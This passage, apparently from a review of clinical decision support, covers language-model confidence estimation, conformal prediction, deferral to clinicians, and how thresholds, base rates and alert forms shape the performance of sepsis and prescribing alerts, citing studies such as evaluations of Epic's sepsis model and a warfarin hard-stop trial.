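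Ren and colleagues compared 27 ways of estimating confidence in Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1, of which 11 worked with GPT-4.1, giving the models between 1% and 100% of each patient's information. On two sets of doctor–patient conversations, stated confidence was best at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones. On written exam cases, agreement between answers was best and stated confidence did poorly. These results seem to conflict with those of Bentegeac and colleagues, who found that token probabilities beat stated confidence in every model. The answer format probably explains much of the difference, since a single-letter answer has one token probability and a written diagnosis has several. An assistant that reads notes and writes out its advice is closer to what Ren and colleagues tested.

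None of the 27 methods checks whether the patient has given enough information to support any diagnosis. Stomach pain and fever fit food poisoning, but they also fit appendicitis. Ren and colleagues' own method, MedConf, looks up the usual symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and has the model mark whether the patient's account supports each one, contradicts it or leaves it out. The model then turns these marks into a score. In their example, the model proposes appendicitis for a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, but the score is only 30 out of 100 because decisive symptoms are missing. With Llama-3.1 on one of the conversation sets, MedConf's AUC was 0.13 higher than the average of the other methods. A language model still writes the final score, so its calibration needs checking too.

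### A second model as checker

A checker takes the case and the first model's answer and estimates whether the answer is right. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose having inexpensive models read everything, a stronger model re-examine what they flag, and people see only the cases that remain unresolved. They argue that sending a mid-range model's flags straight to people would overwhelm them with false positives. This is plausible, but they report no data on it. A checker also helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks, which is a real risk when the two were trained on similar data.

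In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) tested a version of the idea on transcripts of simulated emergency calls. Their software follows a conversation between a clinician and a patient and decides after every two utterances whether to propose a diagnosis or wait. One system they compared, ASPIRE, uses one component to make the diagnosis and another to estimate whether it is correct. ASPIRE spoke when its diagnosis would have been right, or waited when it would have been wrong, in 58% of decisions. DoC, which they trained on whole conversations to decide both what to say and when, did so in 79%. Both components of ASPIRE used the same small base model, so the result is weak evidence about how well a stronger, independent checker would work.

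A language model that hasn't been trained to decide when to speak can do it badly. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) studied an assistant that shows a hint of one to three words during pauses in conversation. About 12% of pauses needed a hint. Small models trained for the decision had F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.81, while a language model that was only prompted scored 0.14, or 0.19 when given four examples. The prompted model was tested on a smaller sample, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

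### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to replace a single confidence number with a list of possible answers. Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses. For each patient, it records the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis, then finds the level that 90 of the 99 probabilities reached, say 7%. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis the model gives at least 7%. If the model gives flu 70%, pneumonia 20% and a cold 5%, the list is flu and pneumonia.

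The guarantee is that the list will contain the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of new patients on average. It holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists. The 90% rate may not hold for each kind of patient, including patients whose lists have a single entry, which matters if the hospital wants the software to speak only in those cases. If 60 of 100 patients have single-entry lists and all ten errors fall among them, only 83% of those lists are right.

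The guarantee also assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they are statistically alike enough for their order not to matter. The COVID-19 pandemic broke this assumption. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, for several prediction tasks with a 90% target, the lists contained the correct answer between 84% and almost 100% of the time on data from before the change, depending on the task. On later data, the range was 12% to 100%. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in every task, so they couldn't show which tasks had failed. A method that adjusts the cutoff as results come in restored the 90% average, but the lists became much less informative.

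A change on the software side can have the same effect. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the task and the trained model the same and changed only how they ran it, for example by storing its weights at lower precision or changing the temperature setting, which controls randomness. Across eight models, they found that tests using identical settings before and after calibration can substantially overstate how often the lists will contain the right answer in use. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one partial remedy, which is to give more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. This improved coverage on a general-knowledge benchmark, but a hospital would still need past cases similar to its new patients.

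### Deferring a case is different from staying silent

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence exceeds a cutoff. Deferral also sends the remaining cases to a person. Developers can apply the cutoff outside the model or train the model to abstain. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), models trained to abstain look better mostly because they answer better, not because they are better at choosing when to abstain.

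Strong and colleagues' system reads spinal MRI reports and decides whether three kinds of narrowing are present at each of six levels of the lower spine. The language model writes one estimate of the probability, and a small classifier computes another from the model's internal activations. On 540 test questions, the written estimate had a calibration error of 27 points, while the classifier's had an error of 1 point. Yet both estimates ranked cases well by uncertainty. The written estimate scored 0.988 and the classifier's scored 0.997 on a measure of accuracy as the least certain cases go to people, where 1 is perfect.

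The system passes the cases with probabilities closest to 50% to a person, along with the model's best reason for and against the finding. In a pilot, 20 biomedical researchers who weren't spine specialists judged the 30 most uncertain cases. If a participant disagreed with the model, they saw its guidance and could change their answer. Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. Because the guidance appeared only after a disagreement, it could not correct errors that the person and the model shared. The study also can't show how clinicians would respond to guidance they saw before forming a view.

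Distance from 50% is the wrong measure of uncertainty for alerts, though it is sensible when the two kinds of error are equally bad. On Strong and colleagues' scale, a patient with a 4% probability counts as 92% certain, even though that patient is just above the 3% threshold in the worked example. Clinical software should defer the cases near its alert threshold.

Deferral tells someone that a case needs their judgment, and it takes up their time. If the software stays silent, nobody knows that it considered the case. Researchers sometimes use "defer" for both. In DoC, it means that the software waits for more of the conversation and sends no message to a clinician. A hospital should not count an assistant's silence as human review, because the assistant has not handed the case to anyone.

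Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested how models choose between diagnosing, asking for more information and handing over to a clinician. They showed three models 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the information about each of 50 synthetic patients, without saying how much was missing. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the information, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more half the time, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Nobody had labeled the right action in each situation, so the results don't show which model chose best.

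Asking for another item did not help Qwen much. It made a diagnosis 68% of the time after seeing one more item it had chosen and 57% of the time after a random item, but about 65% of its diagnoses were right in both conditions. Yang and Wu also compared the three choices with a version that let Qwen only diagnose or abstain. With all three choices, Qwen avoided 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of 105 correct ones. Some new correct diagnoses partly made up for the lost ones, and the overall rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed.

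A model that waits until it is confident may still become confident too early. In Ge and colleagues' test, a classifier that spoke as soon as its confidence passed 50% was right in 54% of its first diagnoses, but in 76% once it had the whole conversation. DoC's first diagnosis was right 77% of the time, and Claude Opus 5's 83%. DoC's training gave 1 point for a correct first diagnosis and took away 4.5 for a wrong one and 1.5 for never giving one. Under those rewards alone, speaking is worthwhile when the diagnosis has more than about a 55% chance of being right. An emergency clinician reviewed DoC's output on 60 calls and rated it helpful in 35 and harmful in 20. The ratings came from only one reviewer, who already knew the correct diagnoses, but a third of calls rated harmful is a high share for advice that nobody requested.

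### Do language models raise problems unprompted?

A model can have well-calibrated confidence in its answers and still fail to mention a problem that nobody asked about. *BehaviorSFT* (Kim, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, BehaviorBench. The team used Gemini models to turn 6,876 published case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into conversations among clinicians, then planted errors, contradictions and omissions. The benchmark has 142,496 tasks of 13 types. In some, the model only has to answer a question, such as what a patient's first temperature was. The seven "proactive" types include noticing a missing test, a drug the patient is allergic to, or an examination finding that conflicts with a scan.

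A majority vote of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 reached an F1 score of 95.4% overall and 94.3% on the proactive tasks. It did worse at detecting omissions (89.5%) and predicting the next clinical step (82.5%). On a harder set of 297 cases, the vote scored 62.8% on proactive tasks. Kim and colleagues picked those cases because leading models, including two of the three in the vote, had repeatedly failed them, so part of the drop comes from this selection.

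The training method puts a marker at the start of each example answer to show whether it should be reactive (answer only the question) or proactive (volunteer a concern). The model learns to choose the marker first and then write an answer that fits it. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, this raised the proactive score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 95.0% to 96.5%, and its score for detecting omissions from 88.5% to 95.1%. On the hard set, its proactive score rose from 65.1% to 68.4%. But its score for checking care against guidelines fell from 94.8% to 93.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 91.5% to 88.4%.

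Three physicians compared answers to 24 tasks and ranked the new method's answers first on average. But they gave the highest score for appropriate initiative to a model that had no extra training and was only told explicitly when to be proactive. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their trained model sometimes speaks up too often.

BehaviorBench is better evidence that models can find a problem than that they would raise one at the right time. The physicians who checked the tasks answered them as multiple-choice questions, and a question about what is missing suggests that something is. The scores also don't show how many warnings the model would give across thousands of ordinary records with nothing wrong in them. The proactive marker is either present or absent, so a hospital has no threshold to adjust. Kim and colleagues mention a possible fix, setting a cutoff on the probability the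 model gives to the marker. That would turn the marker into a confidence gate, and the probability would need calibrating.

### What changes calibration after deployment

A good score can become inaccurate when the patient population changes, even if the disease and the software stay the same. Suppose the condition in the opening table becomes half as common. Patients with a 4% score now have a real risk of about 2%, and alerts that were worth sending now do more harm than good. The score may still rank patients as well as before, so a hospital that checks only the AUC will not notice the problem.

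Ren and colleagues found that diagnostic accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as models received more of the patient's information. A new note template that leaves out part of the history would therefore probably make the advice less accurate, and the removed-answer test gives little reason to expect stated confidence to fall by the right amount. Some information never reaches the record. Ge and colleagues note that emergency crews don't always say aloud what they see, such as a patient's skin color, so software that has only the transcript can't take it into account.

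Replacing or updating the model can suddenly change what its scores mean. Talukder and Haque used the same data to choose the best cutoff for each gate they trained, and the cutoffs ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. For the same base model, the best cutoff was 0.59 after one training recipe and 0.70 after another. Talukder and Haque recalibrate the cutoff whenever the gate changes. A hospital using a vendor's language model may have to recalibrate when the vendor updates the model or changes only the settings it runs with. Between updates, the hospital has to monitor for drift.

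## Rare conditions, false alarms and the choice of threshold

When a condition is rare, even a good model raises mostly false alarms, for the same reason that the sepsis alerts did in the two county emergency departments. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model at three Boston-area hospitals. The model ran in shadow mode, logging scores for live patients without showing the scores to clinicians. They counted a hospital stay as flagged if the score reached 25 out of 100, the cutoff Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

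- Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 stays, a base rate of 3.3%.
- Sensitivity was 62%, so the model flagged 650 of the 1,049 stays with sepsis.
- Specificity was 87.6%, so it also flagged 12.4% of the 30,902 stays without sepsis, about 3,830.
- Of roughly 4,480 flagged stays, 650 were true cases. The positive predictive value was therefore 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

Suppose the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used on a ward where 15% of patients develop sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 93 of the 150 with sepsis and 105 of the 850 without it. The positive predictive value is 47%, so there is only about one false alert for each true one.

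Multiplying the odds of sepsis by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 5 for this model, gives the same results. At a base rate of 3.3%, an alert raises the odds from 1:29.5 to 1:5.9. Even if the model caught every case and raised the same number of false alarms, only 21% of its alerts would be true. For half its alerts to be true while it still caught 62% of cases, it would need a specificity of about 98%.

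The figure for the 15% ward is probably too optimistic, because groups of patients rarely differ only in base rate. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, 7.0% of patients over 69 had sepsis, compared with 0.7% of patients under 34, yet 14% of alerts were true in the older group and 23% in the younger. Specificity was 99.2% in the younger patients and 67.8% in the older ones, many of whom presumably have abnormal results for other reasons. The cutoff that produced few false alarms in the younger patients caught only 35% of their sepsis cases.

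### Counting patients and counting scores

The 14.5% comes from a patient-level evaluation, which counts each hospital stay once. For a stay with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before the sepsis began. For a stay without sepsis, they used the highest score at any time during the stay.

They also ran a prediction-level evaluation. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they checked whether the highest score in the past two hours had reached 25 and whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value from 14.5% to 4%, which means 24 false alerts for each true one.

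Suppose a patient with heart failure never develops sepsis but scores above 25 for ten hours. This counts as one false alarm in the patient-level evaluation and about ten in the prediction-level evaluation. Another patient scores above 25 on Monday, improves, and develops sepsis on Thursday with a low score. The patient-level evaluation counts a miss and leaves out Monday's alerts, which the prediction-level evaluation counts as false.

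Differences in length of stay also make the patient-level result look better than it is. The median stay was 4.7 hours without sepsis and 6.8 days with it, so most patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm. Because 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, there were few true cases left to find during the many later hours of scoring.

Wong and colleagues found the same pattern at four other health systems, though their AUC fell less, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.75–0.85 with a 12-hour window. One likely reason is that their hospitals had trained the model on local records and the Boston hospitals had not. Another is that Tuttle and colleagues averaged results calculated separately for each hour after admission, so the model's score did not benefit from sepsis being more common early in a stay.

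Whether to use the patient-level or prediction-level figure depends on what the alert does. The patient-level figure is close to what staff experience if a score above the threshold puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, while the prediction-level figure is closer if every high score can page a nurse. In the worked example, one true alert was worth about 33 false ones when clinicians acted on half of true alerts, but six when they acted on a tenth. A system with 24 false alerts for each true one therefore passes the test only at the higher response rate.

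Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a time. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms blocked later alerts in patients who went on to develop sepsis.

*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* recommends judging these scores by sensitivity together with measures of workload, such as positive predictive value and the estimated rate of alerts. The C-statistic, also called the AUC, can't show the workload because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

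### A higher threshold means a later alert

Raising the threshold removes false alarms, but it can also delay true ones. Suppose a patient's score is 6 at noon, 10 at one o'clock, 16 at two and 27 at three. A threshold of 9 triggers an alert at one o'clock, and a threshold of 25 triggers one at three. For any patient, the higher threshold can never trigger the earlier alert, and the two alerts coincide only if the score passes both thresholds at once.

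After a study found that alerts from Epic's sepsis model were slow, an Epic spokesperson said that a threshold several points above the one most customers used would make alerts less timely, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. The study covered five hospitals. TechTarget reports that the model was more accurate than older scoring tools at higher thresholds but too slow to be of much use.

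The median lead time can hide this effect because it includes only the cases the model caught. Raising the threshold removes some patients from the calculation, and if those patients had short warnings, the median can rise even though nobody got an earlier alert.

### The Epic Sepsis Model from 2018 to 2026

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, using logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements from the patient's record. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospitalizations, 2,552 (7%) of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model alerted on 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

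In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning that should come before real use. Epic said the researchers' low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but doctors and nurses on the wards should have a higher one.

Epic is right that different users need different thresholds, but that doesn't address the main finding. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms and missed even more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. The threshold was also less hypothetical than Epic suggested. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Michigan had adopted it and that it was within Epic's recommended range.

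Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed. The study found 183 flagged patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each such patient they found.

Part of the disagreement was about when sepsis begins. One of the Michigan researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which they considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

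A more serious problem was that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that the model couldn't tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. The model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers used only scores from before treatment.

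Its accuracy also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for nine hospitals in one of the studies it combined. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. The model ranked patients less accurately where sepsis was more common, which would cancel some of the gain in positive predictive value expected from a higher base rate. Across three studies, the pooled AUC was 0.65. Epic replied that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

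Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own records. Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led the 2026 test of the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters. The table shows the results with each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
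| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value, per patient | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had less than half Michigan's base rate but a higher positive predictive value, because its false positive rate was about a quarter of Michigan's. The scores are not interchangeable, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could miss many of the cases that Michigan catches at 14.

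The new version was better than the first version at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, the first version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and when it caught 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of its alerts were true.

The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour with no blood count available. Wong and colleagues left them out because the model can't give a reliable score in that hour without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the excluded cases count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there and 54% at Emory, where the excluded share was lowest.

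The study also counted only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so it can't show how often the model flagged sepsis that nobody treated. Because clinicians saw the alerts, an alert could have prompted the orders that then counted as evidence of sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, also evaluated this second version, after training it on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. It ran silently on 198,494 encounters in 2024. At a threshold of 9, it flagged 21% of encounters, and 11.4% of its alerts were true. It caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median lead time of 3.4 hours. For patients admitted through the emergency department,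 the best-balanced threshold was 18, which flagged 36% of them.

The results depended heavily on the definition of sepsis. The model had its highest AUC, 0.94, under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, compared with 0.89 under the research definition it was trained on. But its positive predictive value under the quality-reporting definition was just 6.8%, because the better ranking did not make up for the lower base rate. Only 1.2% of encounters met that definition, compared with 2.9% for the research one.

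Unlike the first version, this version performed no worse under the research definition when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before antibiotic or culture orders. However, its AUC fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test. No more than half of its alerts were true at any threshold, and it had a positive net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, where false alarms are given little weight.

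### How many alerts can the staff answer?

Tuttle and colleagues' 4,480 flagged stays occurred over 77 days, or about 58 a day across the three hospitals, even with only one alert per stay. A team that can answer 15 alerts in each 12-hour shift would get through about half of them. A hospital in this position can raise the threshold until the model produces no more alerts than its staff can answer.

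*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes agreeing on such an "alert budget" with the clinical team before training the model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive care unit scores each patient six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, the unit gets six alerts a day. A team that will accept only two a day, with at least one in three worth acting on, needs an alert rate below 1.7% and a positive predictive value of at least 33%.

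There may be no threshold that meets both a limit on the number of alerts and a minimum positive predictive value. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate limits and cites a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea in which the median respondent wanted at least 28.5% of alerts to be true. None of Wong and colleagues' four sites reached that figure while catching 60% of cases, even when each patient was counted only once. More staff would not have helped, because the sites failed the limit on accuracy.

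Another way to limit the work is to have someone filter the alerts. In Britain, the recommended trigger for an urgent review is a score of 5 on the National Early Warning Score, which hospitals calculate from vital signs. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes concern that this threshold would send doctors an unmanageable number of alerts. Some hospitals therefore let senior ward nurses hold back an alert, for instance when the patient already has a treatment plan, but the nurses still have to look at every patient who reaches 5.

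### When capacity and expected benefit disagree

A threshold based on expected benefit is p*, the probability at which an alert is just worth sending, but it may produce more alerts than staff can answer. Suppose that on one shift 5 patients have a 20% probability of the condition, 10 have a 10% probability and 30 have a 5% probability. At the worked example's 3% threshold, all 45 alerts are worth sending, for an expected total of about 109 units. If the team can answer only 15, the hospital should raise the threshold so that only the 15 patients at highest risk trigger alerts. Those patients account for 79 of the 109 units. If the hospital instead sends all 45 alerts and staff answer 15 at random, the expected total is only 36 units, even before subtracting anything for the 30 interruptions that led to nothing. Enough extra staff to answer all 45 alerts would add roughly 30 units to the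 79.

Matching alerts to capacity can go wrong when some patients get attention without an alert. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, give an example with 100 people whose probabilities of needing a service are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each person has a 10% chance of requesting it unprompted and a 60% chance after an alert. If there are 10 places, unprompted requests alone are expected to fill them, so matching demand to capacity would mean sending no alerts, and only about 5 places would go to people who need them. Alerting the 30% most likely to need the service would produce about 25 requests, and about 7 places would go to people in need, even if places were allocated at random among those who ask.

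With 40 places, the best policy in this model is to alert the top 60%, which fills every place. About 26 people in need get the service, compared with 21 if the system alerts only the top 40%.

Filling spare capacity is harder to justify for clinical alerts. Chan and colleagues count only the people in need who get the service, so a false alarm doesn't lower their count when the place would otherwise be empty. A false sepsis alert can lead to unnecessary antibiotics even if the nurse who answers it has nothing else to do. In the worked example, an alert for a patient with a 2% probability loses half a unit. The nurse's free time still matters because it lowers K, the loss from the interruption. If K fell to zero, p* would drop to 1% and the same alert would be worth sending.

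Chan and colleagues also ran a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit achievable with the best threshold. When each model used its best threshold, one with an AUC of 0.806 did up to 22.8% better than one with an AUC of 0.826, because a hospital uses only part of the range of thresholds that the AUC summarizes. In *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), another simulation, the resource limit determined the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 cases. Both simulations depend on assumed limits and responses, so a hospital would need its own figures to know which constraint applies.

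A lower threshold should be judged by the extra alerts it adds, because the average across all alerts can make them look better than they are. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* compares two triggers for a 24-bed ward for older patients. Every ten days, the more sensitive trigger would raise about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false and one for a true event that the other trigger would miss. By the worked example's exchange rates, the more sensitive trigger is worthwhile if clinicians act on half of true alerts, but not if they act on a tenth.

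A hospital can also change who answers alerts. Epic argues that a rapid response team should have a lower threshold than ward doctors. This follows from the formula, since an interruption does less harm when answering alerts is someone's job. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, sent its deterioration alerts to specially trained nurses who reviewed patients remotely. Even with those nurses, its threshold produced only 2.8 alerts a day per 100 patients, according to *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*.

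## When the alert arrives and what form it takes

The hospital also has to choose how the software delivers its message when a patient's probability passes the threshold. It can show a passive note, interrupt with a pop-up, block the order, or contact someone other than the person at the screen. These forms differ in how often clinicians respond to them and how much attention they take up, so each needs its own threshold.

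### Matching the form to the probability and the stakes

The rule for choosing between passive and interruptive alerts also applies to hard stops. Suppose clinicians comply with 95% of true hard stops and 60% of false ones, and each hard stop uses 3 units of attention. The other two forms keep their values from the worked example, in which clinicians act on 10% of true passive alerts and 50% of true interruptive ones. For each of the four findings used earlier, the table gives the probability at which each form becomes the best choice.

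| Finding | Passive alert from | Interruptive alert from | Hard stop from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible anaphylaxis | 0.15% | 0.3% | 1% |
| The worked example | 1.5% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| The same, but the response is risky | 9.5% | 11% | 39% |
| Mild itching | 30% | 68% | never |

At a probability of 5%, the software should block the order for possible anaphylaxis, interrupt for the worked example, and stay silent about the other two. When the response is risky, the threshold for a hard stop rises from 9.5% to 39%, because a hard stop makes clinicians act on many more false alerts. The 1% threshold for anaphylaxis applies when another drug would work almost as well. If going without the drug could do half as much harm as the reaction, the threshold would be 36%.

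Few hospitals would work out three thresholds for every finding. A simpler scheme sorts findings into a few severity levels and sets one or two cutoffs for each, and AI Consult's traffic-light levels are a version of this. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, runs a model at Duke's hospitals to predict which patients will deteriorate. The institute plans to set separate medium, high and critical thresholds for one hospital, based on how well the model has performed there and how many patients the nurses can see.

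There is less evidence for tiered alerts than their popularity suggests. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 studies and found no clear gain in acceptance from grading alerts by risk, offering shortcuts to a corrected order, or requiring a reason for an override. An overall acceptance rate could miss a benefit of tiers, though, because it could stay flat while clinicians paid more attention to the most serious alerts and less to the rest.

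### Pop-ups and passive alerts

Most studies of prescribing alerts report a benefit, but few have strong designs. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts shown at the point of prescribing, and 58 of them (84%) reported better prescribing. Eight of the 13 randomized trials (62%) found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 before-and-after or time-series studies (89%), so some of the improvement in the weaker studies may have come from something other than the alerts. Only 12 of those 56 studies allowed for seasonal changes, and only two of the 13 trials clearly hid upcoming group assignments from the people enrolling participants.

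Bell and colleagues counted the studies that found a benefit but did not pool their results, so the 84% doesn't measure the size of the benefits. Results varied by type of alert. Warnings that combined a drug with a laboratory result improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, while drug-interaction warnings did so in 5 of 10.

Eleven studies reported patient outcomes according to the review's main text, or ten according to its abstract. Seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter stays in intensive care. In another, surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, though the investigators considered the rate acceptable.

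All four studies that used only passive alerts reported better prescribing, but none was randomized. The review therefore can't show whether passive alerts work as well as interruptive ones.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two forms of alert in a randomized trial outside prescribing. When patients checked in at neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, a model estimated their risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the risk was 2% or more, as it was in 596 of 7,732 visits, the software randomly showed either a pop-up or a small notice in the patient's summary panel. Hovering over the notice opened the same message as the pop-up.

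Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and in 12 of 307 with the notice (4%). Both alerts used the same model and threshold, so the difference came from the form. However, the records showed a completed assessment for only 63 of the 121 pop-up patients, which lowers the pop-up's rate to 22%, against 4% for the notice.

In the same clinics a year earlier, with no alert, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits. That figure comes from a phrase search of old notes, so it is weak evidence that the passive notice reduced screening, but nothing suggests the notice helped. A passive tier would add nothing in clinics like these. The trial was too small to show whether the extra assessments protected anyone, and neither group had a recorded suicidal episode in the following 30 days.

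At seven North Carolina cancer clinics that used both forms of a reminder to ask about smoking, about 85% of the completed reminders were pop-ups (Chen, Cutrona and colleagues, 2023, *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*). This evidence is weaker because the same staff had both versions available and the pop-up appeared as soon as they opened the chart.

Passive alerts may get little response because people don't see them. Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, asked 12 hospital clinicians to try a pop-up and a passive version of the same prompt in a laboratory. The prompt recommended an ACE inhibitor, a standard heart-failure drug, for a fictional patient who wasn't taking one. The passive version was a link in a sidebar checklist. Seven of the 12 did not notice it quickly and needed directions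 to it. Some liked it once they knew where it was, and a senior resident who checked every patient's list at the end of the day preferred it. Others found the pop-up annoying, and one said that making it mandatory would lead to less attention.

Several suggested a passive note that turns into a pop-up if nobody has dealt with it by the end of the day. That would suit a finding that needs attention the same day but not immediately. It would also give the hospital a deadline for dealing with the note, which can otherwise sit unread indefinitely.

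### A hard stop for a dangerous drug pair

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania described the combination as "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine. In August 2006, Strom and colleagues began a randomized trial of a hard stop for this combination at two Philadelphia hospitals, and they published the trial in 2010.

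The researchers divided 1,981 clinicians into two groups. In one, ordering one of the two drugs for a patient already taking the other opened a window with a message that the order could not go through. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get around this by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that affects people with weakened immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. The control group had the hospitals' usual safeguard, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber.

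The university's ethics board initially objected to the trial because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that the researchers monitor for harm.

The hard stop changed prescribing. After 111 of 194 hard stops (57%), clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 20 of 148 alerts (14%) in the control group. But the board ended the trial early, after six months, because the hard stop had delayed treatment that four patients needed, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm, although Strom told HealthExec that the intervention "later caused harm".

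At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders. The hard stop changed about 85 more, with one known delay for every 21 of them. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled, but the trial measured only orders. It also counted every reorder as a failure, even if the patient needed both drugs. Strom said that about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals received both, sometimes for good reason.

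The hard stop's override was probably too narrow. It accepted only one medical reason on screen, so a clinician with any other good reason had to make a phone call. A longer list would have sped up needed treatment, but clinicians who expect an alert often pick any reason that gets them past it, as the Alabama physicians did with allergy warnings.

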